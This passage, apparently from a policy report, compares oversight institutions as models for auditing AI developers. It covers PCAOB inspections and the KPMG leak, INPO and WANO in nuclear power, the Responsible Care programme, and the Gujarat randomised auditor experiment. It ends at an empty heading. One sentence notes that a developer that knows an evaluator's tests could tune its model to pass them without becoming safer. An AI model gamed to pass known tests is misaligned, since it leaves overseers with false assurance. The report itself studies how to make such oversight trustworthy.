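The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board is formally a private body, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Public companies fund it through compulsory fees. It employs its own inspectors, and audit firms cannot choose who inspects them. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies and every three years otherwise. It can also fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies, which makes its inspections a form of hierarchical oversight. Peer review continued, but it now focused on audits of private companies.

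Some accounting scholars thought that Congress had given up expertise to gain independence, because the peer reviewers had been practising auditors with current knowledge of the work. The loss may have been modest, since the inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in accounting firms. The inspectors also evidently used the peer reviews to go to the worst-reviewed firms first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12.2% of those that the board inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 2.9% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007.

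Clients nonetheless learned less from the new inspection reports than from peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman compared 545 inspection reports issued up to the end of 2007 with 1,982 peer reviews. Peer-review opinions predicted which firms would gain or lose clients, but the inspection reports did not. Firms with several weaknesses in their inspection reports lost clients more often than firms with none (34.2% against 10.9%), but also gained them more often (32.2% against 21.4%). This probably reflects size, since large firms gain and lose more clients and have more audits for inspectors to criticise.

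The difference arose largely because inspection reports left out information that peer reviews had included. A peer review graded the whole firm and listed problems with its quality controls. An inspection report gives no overall grade, and under the Act the board must keep criticisms of quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. Lennox and Pittman found that clients had responded most to the grade and the quality-control findings in peer reviews.

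The secrecy rule gives firms a strong reason to correct faults, because doing so keeps the criticism private. It gives up some disclosure in the hope of more correction. The published parts of the reports are still useful to some people. *The Association Between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that companies sold new shares at a larger discount if inspectors had criticised their auditor, at least for auditors on the three-year inspection cycle. According to the University of Kansas, Lundstrom's study of litigation found that published inspection findings exposed audit firms to lawsuits.

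### Whether inspection made audits better

A simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of inspection, because other changes around that time could also have improved audits. The Act that introduced inspection barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and required companies to assess their internal controls. Andersen's collapse also frightened the remaining firms.

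*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, found that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 public clients stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had worse peer reviews and inspection reports than the firms that stayed. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox attribute the departures to inspection, although the Act's other costs may also have driven some small firms out. Lennox and Pittman counted only firms that announced their withdrawal in formal filings, and found 103 by the end of 2007.

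Foreign auditors provide a better test. The board is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed inspection with auditors in countries that did not (*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, 2016). The other American rules applied to both groups' clients, and the two groups of auditors did not observably differ before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. This was true whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

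*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) compared companies and auditors that the new oversight reached at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to news about a company's earnings once its auditor came under public oversight, which suggests that they found the figures more believable. The study measures investors' confidence, which could rise without better audits, but Lamoreaux's results make that less likely.

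DeFond and Lennox returned to the question in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). An internal-control audit checks the procedures that a company uses to keep its accounts correct. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's internal-control audits, the firm went on to give more adverse opinions on clients' controls. The increase included clients whose accounts were in fact misstated, so the auditors were not merely becoming more pessimistic. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with the firms doing more work. DeFond and Lennox had seen two reasons why inspections might not improve these audits. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so fixing the faults they find may not help the rest of the firm's work. A tougher audit also costs more and is more likely to displease the client, who may then dismiss the auditor.

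Together these studies give fairly good evidence that public inspection improved audits, but they do not show how much better inspection was than peer review. Lamoreaux compared inspected auditors with auditors whom American inspectors could not inspect, rather than with auditors under an American-style peer review. The board also differed from the peer reviewers in several ways, because it chose the inspectors, had secure funding and could punish firms. No study separates the effects of these features, so a government that copied only one of them for AI could not count on the same result.

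### The KPMG leak and the board's position in 2026

The large audit firms had an incentive to find out which of their audits the inspectors would examine. In 2015 KPMG, whose inspection results had been poor, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential information about coming inspections, including lists of the audits selected. Another inspector who joined KPMG later received more lists from a former colleague at the PCAOB. KPMG staff used the lists to re-examine and improve audit files before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak to the authorities in 2017 after an employee raised it internally, and dismissed several people. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the altered audit work and separate cheating by its auditors on training exams.

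Some firms had done much the same under peer review by working on the selected files before the reviewer saw them. Public inspection at least made this harder, since KPMG had to obtain the lists improperly. But the board depended on inspectors who had worked at audit firms, and those firms could offer them well-paid jobs. An AI developer that knew exactly which tests an evaluator would run could likewise prepare its model for those tests without making it safer in general.

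The board has also been slow to punish firms. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, counted 808 audits by the four largest American firms that inspectors had found seriously defective over about 16 years, but only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their employees (2019). The gap doesn't prove that the board ignored the faults, because an inspection finding can lead to a repair without a fine. Serious faults remained common, however. The board's staff reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. These rates are higher than the rate for audits in general because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits.

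The board's record on access is stronger, although Congress had to help. China had long kept the board's inspectors out. A law passed in 2020 threatened to end American trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect, a threat no peer reviewer could have made. In 2022 Chinese authorities let the board examine firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The first inspections covered eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven.

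The PCAOB's survival depends on politics and the courts. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court let the board continue but struck down the rule that its members could be removed only for good cause. The SEC has been able to dismiss them at will ever since, and it removed the chairman in 2021. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision because it broke the rules for budget legislation. The board kept its legal powers, but its chair resigned that summer at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC installed a new chairman and several new members in early 2026. Anyone proposing a similar supervisor for AI auditors would have to decide how easily a government could dismiss its members.

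## How did peer oversight fare in nuclear power and in chemicals?

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised how the nuclear industry trained operators and shared lessons, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another's plants. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care ten years later, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies in both industries feared that the public would blame all of them for one company's disaster. INPO has probably made nuclear plants safer. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, but its members cut pollution no faster than other chemical firms, and may have cut it more slowly.

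### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO has about 300 staff and borrows about 60 more from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). About every two years, a team that includes experts from other utilities visits each American plant. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and presents its criticisms to the utility's chief executive in person. The standards are meant to describe excellent operation, so a plant can obey the law and still do badly in the review.

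INPO gives each plant a score from 1 (best) to 4, though it used a five-point scale in the 1980s. It does not publish the scores or the reports, but the industry's chief executives learn each other's scores. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed them every utility's rating by name, so a bad score embarrassed an executive in front of the people who best understood what it meant.

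The book's title refers to why the operators cared. An accident at the worst plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close even the best one. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator must also contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the industry's mutual insurer also considers a plant's score when setting what the utility pays for insurance. Because this insurer, which the utilities own, can see the results, INPO can exert some of the financial pressure of the Financial Action Task Force's public lists without publishing anything.

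### Peach Bottom

The limits of this pressure became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, recounted the history in a confidential letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

In December 1984 evaluators from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's peer-review body, told Philadelphia Electric's chief executive that performance at its Peach Bottom plant was declining and that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later they put the plant in the lowest of INPO's five categories. Managers responded defensively, so INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, sent another team and met the company's two top executives privately.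 The plant moved up one category in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down after reports that control room operators had been sleeping on shift.

INPO had access to the plant and had correctly detected weak supervision, but it missed the most alarming result, the sleeping. The NRC learned of the sleeping from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers first and went to the NRC when nothing changed. INPO had reported its findings mainly to the executives whom Pate later blamed for the problem, and they did not correct it.

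After the shutdown, INPO became much more forceful. It told the company's board that the corporate organisation was at fault, while executives told the NRC that the fault lay mainly at the plant. When INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation, an executive refused, then agreed after a long phone call with Pate. The interviews described video games, paper-ball fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. The company's president and chairman left within months.

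It is hard to say how much of this was due to peer pressure. The company was already losing money on a closed plant, and the NRC would decide when it reopened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), the NRC's chairman had rebuked the executives in September and told them not to expect a restart soon. INPO's judgement that the company needed new leadership mattered partly because the regulator could act on it, an example of the shadow of hierarchy. But INPO also drew on four years of visits to supply a diagnosis that the NRC could use.

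Pate also warned the company against adding too many checkers. Its recovery plan included quality-control staff on every shift, a management assistance group and a larger review board. He thought so many monitors would suggest that top management did not trust its own managers, and would make it less clear who was responsible for safety. He believed the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators' behaviour worse, because the operators resented them. Yet without those engineers the NRC might not have found out about it. An AI developer with embedded evaluators could face the same trade-off, and it would be a mistake to treat them as a substitute for managers who are responsible for safety.

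### Whether INPO made plants safer

Jim Ellis, then head of INPO, told the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill how much American nuclear plants had improved since the 1980s. World Nuclear News reported his figures.

| Measure | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum possible power produced in a year | About 63% | About 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 | None at the average reactor |
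| Routine radiation exposure of workers | — | One sixth of the earlier level |

These are large improvements, but power output measures safety only indirectly, and INPO was not the only cause of change. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules, and operators gained decades of experience. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the country's reactors changed hands. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) found no general decline in safety after plants were sold, and some signs of improvement.

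Every licensed operator has been a continuous member of INPO, so nobody can compare its members with similar American plants outside it. The case for INPO rests mostly on its history and on what people in the industry say about it. Rees conducted well over 100 interviews and concluded that INPO had transformed the industry's practices. Utility managers have some reason to praise a system they control, but their regulators agree. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

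INPO also benefits because safe operation often saves money. Jeff Place, its executive vice president for industry strategy, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An operator can therefore gain directly from following INPO's advice. This makes nuclear power a favourable case for voluntary oversight, and it may be weak evidence about safety measures that cost a company money and mainly protect other people.

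Newer companies are less convinced. Camacho reported in April 2026 that of nine companies in a federal programme to test advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some said they might join later, and one thought it too early to commit before the NRC had settled its oversight of small reactors. Peer pressure depends on careless companies taking part, and INPO cannot require them to join.

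Strong peer oversight can also give a regulator a reason to do less. Nieh has justified plans to reduce inspections partly by citing the industry's robust safety culture. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, had already accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. If INPO works partly because the NRC backs it, a weaker NRC could also weaken INPO.

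### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. INPO had evaluated the plant during those years, but the corrosion continued.

The NRC had not stopped the corrosion either, so having two overseers did not help here. Its staff had wanted plants of this type to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001, but the agency let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. INPO later warned other operators about the case and published principles for a strong safety culture.

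Secrecy makes it hard to know how many other faults INPO has missed. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, because INPO did not normally release them to the public. The ruling protected the sharing of frank information with the regulator, but it also meant that people living near a plant had to trust both organisations.

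INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), had a more serious failure. Operators founded WANO in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 2010 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant had been designed to withstand.

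Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO's reviews concentrated on how well people operated their plants, not on whether the plants' designs could survive such an event. Even a perfect review of operations could therefore have missed the danger. WANO later extended its reviews to cover design and preparation for severe accidents, and decided to conduct them more often. Japan's parliamentary investigation found in 2012 that the regulator had been too close to the industry, so WANO had no strong regulator behind it either.

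### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had some of the same motives as nuclear operators. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made following its Responsible Care code a condition of membership. Nash observes that such codes have emerged in industries that citizens and governments see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

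The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The practices set out what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but each one chose by how much. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, and no outsider had to verify them. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

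King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the velvet glove was enough. They used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then compared each factory with others of similar size making similar products:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

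improvement = last year's relative emissions − this year's relative emissions

Suppose that a factory emits 130 units when a typical one like it emits 100, so its relative emissions are 30. The next year it emits 120, while the typical factory has cut its emissions to 80. Its relative emissions are now 40, which gives an improvement of −10. The factory is cleaner than before but has fallen further behind. (The figures are invented, and King and Lenox also standardised the differences so that they could compare industries.)

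King and Lenox found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were those that polluted more than their peers. One would expect this if some companies wanted the programme's good name as protection. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that method relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, and weaker evidence that the programme slowed it down.

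Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. An association looking only at its own members could have presented this as a success. King and Lenox could see the problem because the law required factories outside the programme to report their emissions too. AI has no comparable record of harms and near misses across all developers, so a weak industry programme could look effective for a long time.

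*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Because dirtier companies tended to join the programme, the study predicted membership from factors that should not have affected a plant's own pollution, such as the characteristics of its parent company's other plants. It estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, about four times the average yearly reduction of 4%. The size of the effect depends on the method. An earlier draft found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per unit of output, but only in some of its calculations.

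The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

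If Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to use their peers' advice about accidents. King and Lenox argue that the chemical industry was protecting its public image, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. AI developers may likewise learn readily from one another about failures that annoy customers or leak trade secrets, but act more slowly on dangers to everyone else.

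### When outside certification became compulsory

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could investigate companies and impose sanctions. The industry moved in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports an industry representative's reply to the criticism, which was that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and begun a security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in changing the industry's self-regulation programme.

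From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Emissions fell at both groups of plants. An earlier draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reported that members' plants had higher emissions than the others throughout.

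Certification did not clearly reduce accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Certification may still have had some effect, especially since serious accidents are rare, which makes an effect harder to detect. There may also have been fewer accidents left to prevent if the earlier programme had already prevented many of them.

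These results are a reason not to assume that any outside audit will solve the problem. The auditors mainly certified that a company had a suitable management system, and a company can have one without cutting pollution. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), published by the association under its new name, the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. It also reports a 45% fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, which it links to a rise in the number of facilities reporting them. Without a comparison with non-members, neither figure shows what the audits achieved.

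### Would an INPO for AI work?

An INPO for AI would be a permanent body, and developers would lend it some of their best engineers. Its teams could inspect how each company trains, secures and releases its models, score the company against a common standard, and show the scores to rival chief executives. Unlike a one-off test between rival developers, a permanent body could check whether a company had fixed what it criticised last time. Its success would depend on conditions that made INPO stronger than Responsible Care.

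| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others from one company's disaster | Public backlash, tighter regulation and a shared bill | Mainly a damaged reputation | Possible backlash and regulation, but rivals may gain customers |
| Cost of ignoring criticism | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance and possible action by the NRC | Gentle pressure and no expulsions | Small unless a customer, insurer or government acts |
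| Technical depth | Regular visits by hundreds of experts | Companies assessed themselves | Strong expertise, but no regular industry inspections |
| Regulator in reserve | Can close a plant | Could enforce pollution law, but did not back the codes | Uneven and still changing |

AI developers are only partly exposed to the harm from one another's failures. A catastrophe could lead governments to restrict all of them, but a smaller failure may send the company's customers to its rivals. Suppose that an incident at one developer costs a rival $40 million in new regulation but brings it $60 million in business (invented figures). The rival gains $20 million and has no financial reason to prevent the incident. American utilities in the 1980s had little to gain from a neighbour's accident because they mostly sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices. A law that made AI developers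 share the cost of one another's disasters, as nuclear operators do, would give them more financial reason to prevent those disasters, though it would also make careful companies pay for reckless ones.

A shared threat is not enough to make peer oversight work. Chemical companies knew after Bhopal that the public judged them together, and many still used Responsible Care as cover. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three problems, adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding: bad performers join for protection, members shirk after joining, and companies that stay out share the benefits. A peer oversight body for AI that accepted every developer and punished none would be exposed to all three. If it expelled a developer, it might lose access to the company that most needed checking, unless the expelled company also lost its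 insurance, large customers or permission to operate.

King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry association can impose on its members. If leading AI companies agreed to exclude a competitor or delay its product, they could look very much like a cartel, even if their safety concerns were real. Letting a public regulator decide would reduce this problem, because the companies would supply evidence and the state would impose the penalty.

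Technical depth is the condition AI developers could most easily meet, because they employ the people who know most about how these models are trained and where they fail. But an AI researcher visiting a rival could learn its most valuable methods in an afternoon, a risk that was small when nuclear engineers visited other utilities' reactors. INPO's visitors also had fairly stable reactor designs and many years of operating records to draw on. AI evaluators would need to revise their standards much more often, and they cannot yet count anything that tracks catastrophic risk as well as emergency shutdowns track trouble at a reactor.

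Having a regulator that can step in when peer pressure fails may matter most. King and Lenox point out that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An AI body could do something similar only if an agency had the authority and expertise to act on its warning. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reports that three American states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks and that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. Blocked releases are a threat to developers, but a company has little reason to heed a peer's criticism if it cannot tell whether doing so would satisfy the government. ARI wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards, which would give peer reviewers firmer criteria to cite.

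AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published guidance on testing models and managing risks, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This resembles how INPO spreads lessons from one plant to the rest, and it could be valuable if companies report their own mistakes promptly.

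In its first two years, the Forum announced no regular inspections of its members, no common scores and no penalty for ignoring its guidance, all of which were part of INPO's system. Its six members in 2025 did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. On this record it was closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO, though unlike Responsible Care, it had not made a detailed code a condition of membership. Sharing information can still prevent some failures, as the accident results in chemicals suggest, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe that a member is safe.

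An AI inspectorate would also have to stay out of lobbying. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American Petroleum Institute could not reliably set drilling safety standards because it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could easily meet. Ellis told the same commission that INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. Developers that want their own body to have INPO's credibility would have to place similar limits on its advocacy and let it say things that make their own lobbying harder.

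## What makes paid auditors report what they find?

Most organisations hire and pay their own auditors, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen, so an auditor who wants the client's business next year has a reason to leave faults out of the report. An experiment in India changed this arrangement for about half of the factories that needed an environmental audit in two industrial regions, and false reports fell by about 80%.

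### When honesty costs more than lying

Suppose that an auditor has found a fault and is deciding whether to shade the report, which means making the client look better than the evidence warrants. The client is worth V to the auditor in future profits, and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by q. If the auditor shades the report, there is a chance p that someone finds out. The auditor then loses L, through a fine, a lost licence or a damaged reputation. Shading pays if

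qV > pL

In an invented example, a client is worth V = 100 to the auditor, an honest report has a q = 0.6 chance of losing that client, and a shaded report has a p = 0.1 chance of bringing a penalty of L = 200. Honesty costs the auditor 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, and shading costs 0.1 × 200 = 20. An auditor who cares only about money will therefore shade the report, even though the penalty is twice what the client is worth.

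Back-checks on a sample of the work raise p. Random assignment brings q close to zero, because a client cannot replace an auditor assigned by someone else.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty (qV) | Expected cost of shading (pL) | Better for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, few checks (q = 0.6, p = 0.1) | 60 | 20 | Shading |
| Some back-checks (p = 0.2) | 60 | 40 | Shading |
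| More back-checks (p = 0.4) | 60 | 80 | Honesty |
| Random assignment, few checks (q = 0.05, p = 0.1) | 5 | 20 | Honesty |
| Random assignment and some back-checks (q = 0.05, p = 0.2) | 5 | 40 | Honesty |

Honesty becomes the better choice once p rises above 0.3 or q falls below 0.2. A penalty above 600 would also be enough on its own, but a regulator may hesitate to impose one that could bankrupt an auditor.

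Back-checks can be more powerful than the table shows if an auditor lies often. If it falsifies ten readings and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, the inspector has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, chance of re-measuring at least one. This helps only if catching one false reading brings the full penalty.

An auditor may also gain from a false report in ways that have nothing to do with keeping the client. It can save money by not doing the work, and the client can offer a bribe. If C is the saving and B is the bribe, shading pays if

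qV + B + C > pL

Random assignment sets q to zero, which removes the first term but leaves the bribe and the savings. With the original p and L, lying is still profitable if those two total more than 20, so an assigned auditor still needs checking.

In practice, q can be large. Lennox and Pittman's figures on how often American accounting firms changed peer reviewers suggest a q of about 0.37, though few of those firms had received an unfavourable opinion.

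### Environmental audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

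The safeguards were fairly strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and factories, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them only briefly, so although the penalty L was large, the chance p of suffering it was small.

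Duflo and colleagues ran the experiment with the regulator, using all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money raised for the study |
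| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |

Engineering colleges carried out the back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and their certification did not allow them to compete for audits of these factories. Auditors knew about the back-checks from the start, but their pay did not depend on the results until the second year. The researchers then scored each auditor's accuracy, starting with the error for each pollutant:

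error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and −0.3 meant that they were 0.3 standard deviations too low on average. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

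### What the experiment changed

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system. They found that auditors there had wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The misreporting was most striking for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gas. Auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. They reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

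A reading just below the limit probably attracted less attention than a perfect one. Some very clean factories also received these readings, which made them look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a standard figure than to measure and document a very low one. Auditors may therefore have reported some false readings to save money rather than to please the client.

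Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5% of readings. Auditors had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average under the old system, and the new system reduced this by about 70%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new system. Since the same firms told the truth about some factories under the new system and lied about others under the old one, the improvement is unlikely to have come merely from more honest firms volunteering.

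In a survey about six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

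The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the factories that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones. The regulator's penalties explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was more than ten times over. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Better disclosure led factories to clean up only where a serious penalty was likely. An AI auditor should expect a similar result if its findings go to a body that rarely acts on them.

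The new system also did nothing about factories that avoided the audit. Each year about 30% of the factories submitted no report. Reasons included closure, disputes over eligibility and a willingness to risk the penalty. Some evidence suggests that under the old system, especially dirty factories were among those that stayed away.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including what factories spent on reducing pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300 per factory. These figures rest on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution and count only part of the factories' costs. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories might have learned to bribe the back-checkers.

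### Which part of the package worked?

Every factory under the new system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. With 473 factories, the researchers had too few to test each part separately. An AI regulator that adopted only central payment, for example, could not cite this experiment as evidence that central payment alone would work.

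The parts probably depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business, and back-checks have to overcome that incentive. If nobody checks the auditors' work, they can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Auditors who are assigned at random but paid too little to cover the measurements would also have a reason to invent them.

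The fee increase alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but travelling to the factory and measuring everything cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings. An auditor that switched from invented readings to real ones would therefore have earned slightly less on average. Higher fees may still have helped, since an auditor with better-paid work has more to lose if the regulator decertifies it.

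Accuracy pay began a year after the other parts of the new system, so its effect is somewhat easier to isolate. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year as factories cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. There was no comparable jump under the old system. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Under the old system, auditors also became more accurate after a surprise back-check at another of their clients, which is tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy on their own.

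### When the buyer pays

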